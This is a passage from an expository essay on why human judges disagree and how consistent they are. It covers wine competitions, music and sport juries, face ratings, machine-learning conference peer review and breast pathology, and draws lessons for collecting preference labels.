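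The classifier worked from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. At first, it identified the right annotator only 41.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, because explanations of the same item tend to be similar whoever writes them. After the researchers removed much of the item's content from the embeddings, accuracy rose to 56.5%. They then averaged the embeddings of many explanations by the same person, which cancels out more of the content and keeps what the explanations have in common. With groups of 50, accuracy reached 96.4%. A second dataset, in which four other annotators rated how closely two sentences match in meaning, showed the same pattern.

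The annotators clearly differ in stable ways, but the classifier may recognize more than how they reason. One wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most words like "might" and the most first-person pronouns. Chen and colleagues shuffled the names among the explanations of each item 5,000 times and found that differences in style were much larger in the real data than in the shuffled data. When they removed the parts of the embeddings that such features could predict, the classifier still identified the annotators almost perfectly. What remains may include reasoning, but it may also include habits of phrasing that were not on their list of features.

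An annotator with a recognizable writing style can still label inconsistently. They might always write long, cautious explanations but choose a different label every time they see the same item. The annotators did favor different labels, with one choosing "neither" most often and another choosing "contradicts" most often. But all the labels come from the first round, so they can't show whether anyone would repeat a choice months later. One label and explanation also often aren't enough to identify the writer, so the results show much more about annotators' general tendencies than about their views of individual items.

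The explanations do suggest what some of these tendencies are. One item describes a man as "a bad lot", and annotators had to decide whether it follows that he is dishonest. One annotator answered that bad people can be honest or dishonest. This person wanted the text to guarantee the conclusion, while someone else might accept what an ordinary reader would infer. Chen and colleagues found recurring differences of this kind in how the annotators checked evidence and handled missing information. A line in the instructions about how strictly to read might remove many of these differences.

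## Whether judges agree with themselves: wine, music, sport and faces

The annotators in VariErr never labeled an item twice, but some wine competitions serve judges the same wine more than once without telling them. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports four years of such trials at the California State Fair.

Each year from 2005 to 2008, 65 to 70 expert judges worked in panels of four. Each panel received a flight, or series, of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges placed all three samples in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave one sample a bronze and another a gold.

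Two judges who disagree about a wine may have different tastes, but that can't explain why one judge gives the same bottle both a bronze and a gold. A change between adjacent medals is weaker evidence of inconsistency. On one international scale, bronze starts at 80 points, silver at 85 and gold at 90, so a judge who moves from 84 to 85 changes the medal with a single point.

Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If the same is true of preference labels, annotators probably repeat their choices more often when one response is plainly bad than when both are good.

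For every panel, Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. Only about half of the panels based their awards solely on the quality of the wine, meaning the differences between wines that show up across judges (the item effect). The other half may therefore include panels whose members had steady but different tastes, as well as panels whose members were erratic.

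Other trials also found judges to be inconsistent, though not random. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, proposed that an expert's scores should agree with their own earlier scores at a weighted kappa of at least 0.7, a measure that counts large mismatches more heavily. In each of two studies, fewer than 30% of the judges met that standard. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) examines four tastings in which judges unknowingly rated the same wine again. About a third came within one rank of perfect consistency and two thirds within two ranks, closer than chance would produce.

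### Consensus, personal taste and chance in wine scores

Robert Ashton's 2012 review of wine-judging studies found that experienced judges agreed with themselves more than with each other, though not very closely in either case. As with preference labels, this gap suggests that some of the disagreement between judges is stable.

Bodington (2017), in *Disentangling Wine Judges' Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference*, built a model in which a score has three sources: the consensus about the wine, the judge's own view of it, and chance. The model fits better than one in which scores are purely random. Bodington also used repeated tastings to show that competitions give awards based on a single draw from each judge's range of possible scores. If they used each judge's average over many tastings, different wines would win.

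It is difficult to tell which judges score at random. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) used correlations to assess 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly with those of other judges, but about 10% of judges were indistinguishable from people scoring at random. Because the test relies on agreement with others, a judge with consistent but unusual tastes could also fail it. A developer who drops annotators for disagreeing with their colleagues could likewise lose consistent ones. It would be fairer to test whether annotators give the same answer when an item is repeated without their knowledge.

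*Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reports that correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 California State Fair mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.7. At a correlation of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of a four-judge panel a reliability of 0.8. A panel's average can therefore be fairly reliable even when its judges are rather inconsistent. *Wine Stars & Bars* (Bodington, 2025) also shows that a panel can reach the same total score through complete agreement or apparent randomness.

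### Random playing order in a piano competition

A jury can't hear the same live performance twice, but a random playing order offers another way to detect error. The order should be unrelated to talent, so it shouldn't predict the results.

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium draws the pianists' playing order at random before the first round and keeps it until the final, in which two pianists play on each of six evenings. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, describes data on all 132 piano finalists in eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. Those who played on the first evening were less likely to finish near the top, and so were those who played first on any evening. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, had already found that the final ranking depended on the day of the performance, especially for piano.

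The finalists have one week to learn a new concerto, which the jury does not know either. Perhaps jurors appreciate the piece more after hearing it a few times. The order of appearance might also affect the playing, if opening the final is more stressful than performing on the fifth evening. In that case, the jury may have judged the performances correctly, but the ranking would still be an unfair measure of talent.

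Other competitions show the same pattern. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya found that a randomly assigned running number influenced experts' scores in the New Wave Song Contest. According to Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First*, the psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that later contestants did better in Eurovision and in figure skating, whether judges scored them after each performance or at the end.

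If every juror marks down the pianist who plays first by the same amount, comparing the jurors' marks can't reveal the error. Checking whether each juror agrees with themselves probably wouldn't reveal it either, since they would give the same mark again if the evening were repeated exactly.

Later success isn't an independent check on the jury either. Ginsburgh and van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the random order to separate the effect of a high rank from that of talent, and found that the rank itself helps a pianist's career. Critics may later admire the winners partly because the winners got more opportunities to be heard.

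Large juries can also share a passing fashion. Ginsburgh compared the Oscars for best picture from 1950 to 1980 with three lists of the best films ever made, all published in the late 1990s. In 18 of the 31 years, the Oscar didn't go to the film that the lists favored. *The Greatest Show on Earth* won for 1952 but appears on none of the lists, while *Singin' in the Rain* wasn't nominated but appears on all three. Critics in the 1990s had fashions of their own, so the Academy wasn't necessarily wrong, but the comparison shows that a vote by thousands of people (5,600 in 2003) can precisely measure an opinion that won't last.

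### What a scoring code changes in gymnastics

Gymnastics judges score routines using a detailed code, which is meant to make their scoring consistent. The code gives each skill a difficulty value and sets a deduction for each type of fault in execution, including a full point for a fall. Without these shared values and deductions, one judge might prefer a daring routine with a wobble and another a clean but easier one.

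A code of this kind can raise agreement by helping judges notice the same faults, which reduces error. It can also raise agreement by setting how much faults weigh relative to difficulty, in which case judges may agree on the score while still disagreeing about which routine was better. To tell these effects apart, researchers could have the same judges score recorded routines with the code and also say which routine they think is better overall. If agreement rose only on the official score, the code would have made scoring more uniform without changing the judges' own opinions about which routine was better.

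In a thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Helder compared gymnasts' results in qualification and in the final and found no overall effect of starting order. In competitions that allowed a brief warm-up on the apparatus, however, gymnasts who started second, third or seventh did better than those who started first. A code might protect judges from being influenced by order, but these results don't settle whether it does, because they concern scores rather than agreement between judges, and the gymnasts may have performed differently.

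Research on faces provides better evidence that narrower questions produce more agreement. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) compares simple judgments of directly visible qualities, such as how masculine a face looks, with complex ones, such as how trustworthy it looks. The variation that people shared was larger than the variation peculiar to each person for simple judgments, but smaller for complex ones. A developer who replaces "which response is more helpful?" with "which response contains fewer factual errors?" should expect a similar rise in agreement.

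### Private and shared taste

Psychologists who study beauty often separate shared taste (the item effect) from private taste (the item-by-annotator effect). The reliability figures they report often describe the average rating of a large group, which can be highly reliable even when individuals agree only weakly. If two people's ratings correlate at only 0.34, the average of 40 people's ratings still has a reliability of about 0.95. For a long time, these high figures made it seem that people mostly agree about which faces are attractive.

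Separating shared taste from private taste requires people to rate the same items more than once. Suppose one person's two rounds of ratings correlate at 0.6, and two different people's ratings correlate at 0.3. Leaving aside differences in strictness, which correlations ignore, shared taste accounts for 30% of the variation, private taste for another 30%, and occasion noise for 40%. Private taste is then half of the stable variation. Johannes Hönekopp introduced this share as the "beholder index" in 2006, and found that private and shared taste contribute about equally to judgments of facial attractiveness.

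Psychologists at Princeton University later tested the approach on three kinds of image. They recruited 124 people online and had each rate the beauty of 50 images from 1 to 7, then rate all 50 again in a new order. One group saw faces, another saw unfamiliar computer-generated objects, and a third saw grids of randomly colored squares.

The middle columns of the table give the reported correlations. The last two columns convert these into rates of agreement on a choice between two images, using the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The conversion assumes that ratings follow a bell curve and that people choose whichever image they would rate higher at that moment.

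| Images | Correlation with own second rating | Correlation with another person's rating | Implied self-agreement on a choice | Implied agreement with another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 | 71% | 61% |
| Objects | 0.49 | 0.00 | 66% | 50% |
| Color grids | 0.07 | 0.00 | 52% | 50% |

With only one round of ratings, the objects and the color grids would have looked the same, because people didn't agree with each other on either. The second round shows that people had their own stable tastes in objects but almost no stable opinion of any one grid. The objects fit the pluralist reading, and the grids fit the view that there was no preference to record. Faces are a mixture, and preference labels may well be too.

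Even people rating the grids differed steadily in strictness, so a person can be predictable without having a view about any particular item.

The same researchers analyzed an experiment in which Princeton students rated each image ten times. For faces, the correlation between students rose from 0.38 with two ratings each to only 0.49 with ten. If their disagreement were mostly occasion noise, averaging each student's ten ratings should have brought them close to full agreement. For objects, the correlation stayed at 0.02, partly because many students had opposite tastes and their negative correlations canceled out the positive ones.

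Private taste made up about half of the stable variation for faces, as Hönekopp had found, and nearly all of it for objects. The share for faces would be well over half if it included differences in how strictly people rate. Including them makes sense if people who give higher marks find faces more beautiful, but not if they only use the scale differently.

These estimates need a lot of data. Only 19 students rated the faces, and when the researchers used just two of the ten rounds, the estimated shared part ranged from 39% to 62% depending on which two they picked. The same students could therefore appear to have mostly shared or mostly private taste. In simulations, estimates became reasonably precise with at least 60 raters and 30 items.

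People seem to agree more about faces than about many other things. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, cite studies in which private taste contributed three times as much to beauty ratings as shared taste.

The split between shared and private taste also depends on the study's design. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, the shared part was larger when the faces were more diverse and when people gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a rating on a graded scale. Yes-or-no answers leave out some private taste, because two people who both say yes may differ a lot in how strongly they feel.

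### How much one person's ratings vary

People who remember their earlier ratings can look more consistent than they are, and Pombo and colleagues tried to measure by how much. They paired each of 75 photographs with a short first name, such as Brooke or Paul, and had 50 people rate the beauty of the photographs from 1 to 7. The participants then rated the photographs again and, in a separate round, rated each one from memory, seeing only its name.

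The differences between participants' first and second ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91 points when they could see the photograph and 2.23, after a correction for guesses, when they had only the name. The researchers treated the second rating of a visible photograph as a combination of a fresh impression and a memory, with more weight given to the more precise source. If precision is 1 divided by the variance, the fresh impression has a precision of 1/0.91² − 1/2.23², or about 1. Without memory, the standard deviation would therefore have been about 1.00 instead of 0.91.

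That correction is small, and may be too small. Seeing a photograph again is probably a much better reminder of an earlier rating than seeing the name Brooke, so the name test likely underestimates how much people remembered. Memory also had a much larger effect when there was only one image to rate.

Pombo and colleagues ran the same experiment with a question that has a correct answer. Participants rated how far ellipses had been squashed from a perfect circle, after seeing examples of a 1, a 4 and a 7. Their two ratings of the same ellipse differed with a standard deviation of 0.97, slightly more than for beauty.

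This makes inconsistency weaker evidence that a question has no settled answer. An annotator who gives the same response two very different scores may have no view about it, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for many of their cases. But people also waver on questions of fact when they are looking straight at the answer.

The previous image can affect a rating too. To test this, Pombo and colleagues had new participants rate the images twice more, once in the original order and once in a new one. The order made no significant difference for the photographs, which showed varied subjects, but a new order increased the variance of the differences by about 25% for the ellipses. Ratings of ellipses moved towards the rating the person had just given and away from the shape they had just seen.

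The researchers suspected that order matters more when the items are similar. If so, order may affect annotators who judge many responses to the same request in a row more than those who move between unrelated topics.

### Applying these findings to preference labels

The wine results can't be used as an error rate for preference labels. A judge's palate tires over a long flight, and a dry, acidic wine can seem refreshing after several sweet ones. The wine can also change as it warms up or stands in the glass, although Hodgson's judges at least tasted samples from the same bottle. Written responses don't change between readings or leave a taste that affects how the next one is judged.

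Fatigue does have an equivalent in annotation. Annotators who read long responses for hours may skim more towards the end of a session, and de Langis and colleagues found that annotators often skip the last words of a response. Expectations can also affect judgments. Bodington describes an experiment in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told that they came from California. An annotator who recognizes the style of a well-known AI system might be similarly influenced.

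Most preference labels also compare two responses side by side, so drift in an annotator's standard during the day cancels out, just as strictness does. Drift can still affect wine scores, because judges often score one wine before tasting the next.

Memory is probably a bigger problem when repeating text than when repeating wine. Hodgson could hide three samples of one wine among 30 because judges couldn't recognize it reliably. An annotator is much more likely to recognize an unusual request about a lost promotion, and may remember both their choice and the reason for it. Mixing the repeats with many other pairs should help.

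The numerical shares for faces and beauty don't carry over to ratings of model responses, because they depend on what people judge. Suppose shared and private taste each contribute a variance of 2 to ratings of responses from one good model, so private taste makes up half of the stable variance. If the developer adds responses from a much weaker model that nearly everyone dislikes, the shared variance might rise to 6. The private share would then fall to a quarter, although nobody's taste had changed.

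## Whether expertise and discussion produce agreement: peer review

Peer review of research papers is a good test of whether knowledge, effort and discussion are enough to make people agree. Reviewers judge texts, as annotators do, but they know the field, give written reasons and often discuss a paper before someone decides whether to accept it. They also take longer than wine judges, who score a glass in minutes, or people rating faces, who take seconds.

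### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the program of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two committees (mostly at random), and had both committees review the 170 papers independently. Four papers dropped out. The committees made these decisions on the other 166:

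| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, and each accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each had accepted the same number of papers as it did but chosen them at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%. Kappa is therefore 0.33, a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

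By 2021, NeurIPS was receiving more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers complained that its decisions had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who chaired the 2021 program, repeated the experiment and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. This time the committees didn't know that any papers had a duplicate. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, and each again rejected about half of what the other accepted. Kappa was about 0.34, so growth doesn't seem to have made the decisions noticeably more random.

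Agreement was lowest on the best papers. One committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special presentation and the other recommended 25, but they had only 3 in common. Picking at random would have produced about one match. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* describes a similar pattern in grant applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top ones. Part of that gap arises because reviewers who rarely call an application fundable will seldom both choose the same one. Still, Hodgson's wine judges were also more consistent about the wines they disliked.

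The 2021 reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. The committees agreed on about 96% of papers, but nearly all of these were papers that neither had flagged, and kappa was only about 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about what reviewers should flag, which better instructions might reduce. Developers who collect harm labels may face the same problem.

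### How area chairs explained the split decisions

At NeurIPS, an area chair oversees a paper's reviewers and recommends a decision. In 2021, two committees reviewed some of the same papers and reached different decisions on 203 of them. After the conference announced its decisions, the organizers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of these papers, and received responses about 99 of them. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and said there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right.

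The comments give some support to each reading of disagreement. Sometimes one committee missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other found, which is clearly an error. In other cases, experts disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how much its limitations mattered, as one would expect on the pluralist reading. The borderline papers may have been nearly equal in quality, or there may have been no settled answer about whether to accept them.

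The 48% may be too high an estimate of how many decisions were close. When area chairs made their recommendations, they could mark a decision as one that might go the other way. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that the disagreement rate drops from 23% to 16% if splits involving such a decision are counted as agreement. So chairs had marked a decision this way in only about 30% of the splits. Some chairs may have called a paper borderline afterwards because they had just learned that their colleagues disagreed, or to be polite.

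The 45% who stood by their decisions were defending a decision they had already made, so their answers don't measure how often they would reach the same decision if they judged the paper afresh. Those who responded may also have been more diligent than those who didn't, and only 18 papers drew responses from both committees.

### Agreement among experts in other fields

Journal reviewers also show low agreement, so NeurIPS is not unusually inconsistent. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34. Studies that reported kappa instead had an average of 0.17. Larger studies found less agreement, perhaps because small studies were easier to publish when they found high agreement, so even these averages may be too high.

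Bornmann and colleagues found no significant difference in reviewer agreement between disciplines, although one might expect natural scientists to agree more than social scientists because they share more theory. Hiding authors' names from reviewers also made no significant difference.

Grant reviewers also disagree. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Experts hand-picked for their knowledge of a topic disagreed slightly more than members of general panels, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Perhaps panel members develop a common standard by working through many applications together, while specialists each apply the standards of their own field.

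The researchers also measured how far each reviewer's score fell from the average score for that application. Only 3.1% of the variation in these distances arose because some reviewers were consistently further from the average than others. Another 24.1% arose because some applications divided reviewers more than others, and 55.2% remained unexplained at the level of individual reviews. If preference labels follow the same pattern, a developer who drops the most unusual annotators will remove little of the disagreement.

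Hesselberg and colleagues attribute most disagreement to ambiguity in the applications and natural variability in human judgment. But a reviewer who is not unusual in general can still have a stable, unusual opinion of one application. The unexplained part of the disagreement would include such opinions as well as occasion noise.

Even people who know a paper thoroughly disagree about its quality. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Since they are very unlikely to have misunderstood their own papers that often, they may have valued different things about them or had no firm view of how two quite different papers compared.

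### How much of a score belongs to the paper

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much the 2014 reviewers' individual opinions contributed to their scores. Reviewers rated each paper from 1 to 10, and most rated about four papers. The model for these scores resembles the one for annotators' ratings:

The estimated variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for the remainder.

Calibration subtracts each reviewer's estimated offset. With the offset removed, quality and the remainder each account for half of the variance, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that about half of a calibrated score is subjective. Under their model, two calibrated scores for the same paper differ by about 1.3 points on average, which is more than the one point between a 5 (marginally below the acceptance threshold) and a 6 (marginally above it).

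The remainder mixes opinions that reviewers would still hold on another day with occasion noise. The word "subjective" suggests only the opinions, but no reviewer scored a paper twice, so the proportions are unknown.

The duplicated papers offer a way to test the 50% figure, using a calculation that is not from Cortes and Lawrence. If a single calibrated score has a reliability of 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.75 between the averages of two separate groups of three reviewers. The two committees' averages correlated at 0.55. With 166 papers, chance would usually produce an error of no more than about 0.1 in this figure, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.55 implies that a single reviewer's reliability was only about 0.29.

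The acceptance decisions also fit a correlation of 0.55 better than one of 0.75. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts its top quarter, a correlation of 0.75 would lead each committee to accept about 64% of the papers the other accepted. With a correlation of 0.55, the overlap would be about 51%, which is very close to the actual figure.

### What discussion changes

Discussion could explain why reviewers on the same committee agreed more than the comparison between committees suggests. Suppose one reviewer persuades two colleagues that a paper's main idea is trivial, and all three lower their scores. The other committee never hears this argument. Most papers went to only one committee, so the variance model treats such agreement as part of the paper's quality.

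We can add a term for opinions shared only within a committee. To fit both the 50% estimate and the correlation of 0.55, about 37% of the variance in a calibrated score would have to come from the paper, 13% from the committee and 50% from the individual reviewer. Discussion may not explain all of the committee's share, because an area chair who picked like-minded reviewers would have the same effect.

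Beygelzimer and colleagues recorded the 2021 scores before and after discussion. Before discussion, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.25 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.31 if each had three. Both figures are close to the 0.29 for 2014 and well below 0.50, as we would expect if discussion had inflated the 2014 estimate.

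After discussion, the correlation between committees was 0.586, almost the same as before. If discussion had mainly corrected random mistakes, it should have moved both committees towards the same view of each paper and raised the correlation more. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

Earlier studies of grant panels had similar results. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that in those studies, discussion reduced disagreement among raters but did not make the final score more reliable overall. Discussion can still help, for instance when one reviewer has noticed a fatal error. But a developer who has annotators discuss contested pairs should keep the labels they gave beforehand, because agreement reached in discussion is weak evidence of what another group would decide.

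### Estimates from public reviews

Duplicating reviews is expensive, so Huang (2026) tried to estimate the same inconsistency without it. *The Review Lottery*, published in October 2026, covers nine years of public scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. There are 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. The method has three steps:

1. For each year, estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from paper quality and how much from reviewers.
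2. Use past decisions to estimate which combinations of scores lead to acceptance.
3. Generate scores from two imaginary committees for each paper and count how often their decisions differ.

With the number of reviewers that ICLR used each year, the imaginary committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers. Quality accounted for 38% (in 2021) to 58% (in 2017) of the variance in scores. Huang calls the rest reviewer noise, but it includes differences in reviewers' strictness and stable opinions as well as occasion noise. The public data don't identify reviewers, so the method can't separate the three.

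These figures look close to the 26% and 23% from NeurIPS, but the 2021 figure includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, so the committees could not disagree about them. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. For 2021, at the same acceptance rate, Huang's method gives 24.0% with three reviewers per committee and 21.9% with four, probably the usual number at NeurIPS. The method therefore seems to overstate how consistent committees are.

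Discussion may again be responsible. ICLR publishes only the final scores, so the method counts any convergence during discussion as evidence of quality. Huang cites a study in which disagreement among ICLR reviewers fell by 9–10% after authors responded to the reviews.

Area chairs' decisions may also be somewhat unpredictable. When Huang added randomness to the decisions, the estimate for four reviewers rose from 21.9% to 25.7%, close to the experimental result. But this randomness can't explain why the imaginary committees' average scores correlated at 0.67, compared with 0.59 in the experiment, because reviewers give their scores before the chair decides. Convergence could explain the difference, although the ICLR papers may also have varied more in quality.

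The comparison with NeurIPS is a fairly weak test. When Huang assumed that quality accounts for only 20% of the variance, the method gave 25.6%, which also fits the experiment. The test can therefore rule out reviewers who are much more consistent than estimated, but it can't rule out reviewers who are much noisier. Huang also made several choices after seeing the results and describes the analysis as exploratory.

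In 2020, ICLR reviewers had only four possible scores, and all the reviewers of a paper gave the same score for 24% of papers, compared with 5–13% in other years. Scores matched more often because there were fewer options, but decisions were no more stable: the estimated disagreement between committees of three was 22.8% in both 2019 and 2020. A developer who replaces a detailed preference scale with a simpler one could likewise see more agreement between annotators without getting more reliable judgments.

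### Making reviewers look at the same things

Reviewers with the same standards may still disagree because they notice different problems. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into individual claims. Only 34% of a reviewer's claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews, even counting those made in a different form or at another level of detail.

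They then used a method that ecologists developed to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If reviewers keep raising issues that nobody else has mentioned, many more probably remain. By this estimate, one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that enough reviewers from the same pool would eventually raise.

Liu and colleagues propose a checklist of 100 questions based on past criticisms, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. A checklist should reduce variance by directing all reviewers to the same issues, but it may add bias if it distracts them from other things that matter. Liu and colleagues therefore judge it by average squared error, which reflects both variance and bias.

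The main tests of the checklist used language models as reviewers, with 30 papers each from NeurIPS and ICLR. For committees of three, the checklist reduced the error by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. Its advantage shrank in larger committees, because adding reviewers reduces variance but leaves the checklist's bias unchanged. On NeurIPS papers, the advantage disappeared at about ten reviewers.

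"Error" here means distance from the average score that nearly 50 simulated reviewers gave without the checklist. Lower scores would therefore count as biased if the checklist revealed a serious flaw that most of these reviewers had missed, and scores would count as accurate if the checklist led everyone to repeat a common mistake. The simulation also assigned each reviewer without a checklist a narrow range of issues, and this design builds in the assumption that much of the variance comes from uneven attention.

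A small experiment with people also had promising results. Twenty participants ranked sets of three NeurIPS papers, with or without a checklist that a language model had filled in. They put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the checklist and 22% with it. But the correct order was again the one from NeurIPS, and the checklist came from NeurIPS reviews, so it may have taught participants to predict what NeurIPS reviewers like. The benefit could also be much smaller for experienced reviewers, because these participants did little better than guessing without the checklist.

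Liu and colleagues also tested whether criticisms that reviewers agree on are more likely to be correct. If reviewers' mistakes are independent, a criticism made by two separate committees should be correct more often than one made by only one committee. They used a language model to check claims about 101 papers against the papers themselves, and found that shared criticisms were no more likely to be correct. Overall, the papers contradicted 18% of the concrete claims.

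This comparison may understate how often shared criticisms were correct. The language model checked the final versions of accepted papers, which authors could revise after review. If both committees complained about a missing experiment, the authors were probably more likely to add it, and a correct criticism would then look false. Most of the contradicted claims (89%) were that something was missing.

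Area chairs nevertheless relied heavily on agreement. In their notes, they mentioned 6% of the issues that one reviewer raised, 27% of those that two raised and 57% of those that three or more raised. Among issues that the same number of reviewers raised, correct criticisms were not clearly more likely to be mentioned than incorrect ones. The chairs may have been trying to summarize the reviews fairly, but they rarely mentioned a correct point that only one reviewer had raised.

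### Scores and later citations

To check reviewers' judgment by something other than their agreement, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the papers' later citation counts. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051 ± 0.049, too small to distinguish from zero. Among rejected papers that they could trace to publication elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

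The contrast may be smaller than it appears. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and this narrow range weakens any correlation with citations. If scores and citations correlated at 0.20 across all papers, and the conference accepted the quarter with the highest scores, we would expect a correlation of about 0.10 among accepted papers and 0.15 among rejected ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers, 0.051, is only one standard error below 0.10. So scores may have been weakly related to citations among accepted papers as well as rejected ones.

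Citations also measure attention, which depends on fashion and on how many people work on a topic. A careful paper about an unpopular problem may deserve its high score but receive few citations. The result doesn't show that reviewers misjudged correctness or clarity, but it gives a conference little reason to treat small differences between good papers as differences in future influence.

Cortes and Lawrence suggest improvements to reviewing but warn against removing its subjective element. Under the 2014 instructions, reviewers were to consider technical quality, clarity, originality and significance, and combine these into one score. Two reviewers who weigh originality and technical quality differently will disagree about an original but technically weak paper even if neither has missed anything. The organizers could make them agree by fixing the weights or scoring only what is easy to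 check, but that would mean choosing which kinds of research to favor.

Bornmann and colleagues cite the argument that a review panel with low agreement may be highly competent because its members represent many views of what makes research valuable. Cortes and Lawrence would change how people use review decisions, giving less weight to publication at top conferences when judging individual researchers.

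## What disagreement means when the truth can be checked: medicine

Citations measure attention as well as quality, so they were a weak check on the NeurIPS reviewers. Doctors who read medical images sometimes have a much better check. If a radiologist sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and a biopsy soon shows cancer, the reading was wrong, even if every colleague agreed with it.

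In a 1994 study, Joann Elmore and colleagues had ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. The researchers already knew that 27 of the women had breast cancer. Each radiologist recommended immediate further tests for between 74% and 96% of the women with cancer, and for between 11% and 65% of the women without it. Disagreement about whether a woman had cancer is noise in this case, since each woman either had it or didn't.

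Disagreement about whom to send for further tests is less clearly a matter of error. Suppose five women in a thousand have cancer. One radiologist finds four of the cancers and sends 50 healthy women for tests. Another finds all five but sends 150 healthy women. Both have made errors, but which is better depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. They may even see the same things in every image and differ only in how suspicious it must look before they recommend tests. A biopsy can't settle where to set that threshold. Harm labels involve a similar trade-off, because two annotators may see the same risk in a response but differ in how much they mind an unnecessary refusal.

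### Breast biopsies, read twice

Pathologists also disagree about the biopsies. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 US pathologists each read 60 slides from a set of 240. They chose among four diagnoses: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three leading specialists had diagnosed every slide independently and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis.

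In a companion study, 49 pathologists read their 60 slides again at least nine months later. Together, the two studies allow a comparison that is rarely possible with preference labels:

| Diagnosis | Pathologists' agreement with the panel | Panel members' agreement with their own later consensus | Self-agreement after nine months or more | Agreement between two pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
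| Benign | 87% | 91% | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% | 92% | 89% |

Atypia stands out in every column. On one slide that the panel called atypia, 13 of 27 pathologists agreed, 9 called it benign, and 5 called it DCIS.

If this disagreement came from some pathologists being consistently stricter than others, each pathologist should usually have repeated their own diagnosis. They did so only slightly more often than a colleague would have agreed with them. For atypia, pathologists disagreed with themselves 47% of the time and with each other 57% of the time, so the formula for the persistent share implies that only about 18% of the variation is persistent. For the other three diagnoses, the share is between 24% and 30%. These figures are rough, because the uncertainty in self-agreement alone would allow anything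 from 7% to 28% for atypia, and the two columns come from somewhat different groups of pathologists. Still, most of the disagreement about atypia seems to come from individual pathologists being inconsistent in their own diagnoses.

When pathologists waver over a slide, that doesn't show that it has a correct diagnosis. Elmore and colleagues note that tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and that doctors impose the boundaries between diagnoses. A slide near a boundary could be slightly on one side of it, or the definitions might be too imprecise to place it on either side. Pathologists would hesitate in both cases.

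The panel could establish by discussion whether a slide showed invasive cancer. Two members had missed a tiny area of invasion on one slide, and the panel confirmed it when they met. The panel's diagnosis of atypia looks more like a convention. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than those of the other pathologists. The other pathologists also received no standard definitions, so shared criteria might have raised agreement.

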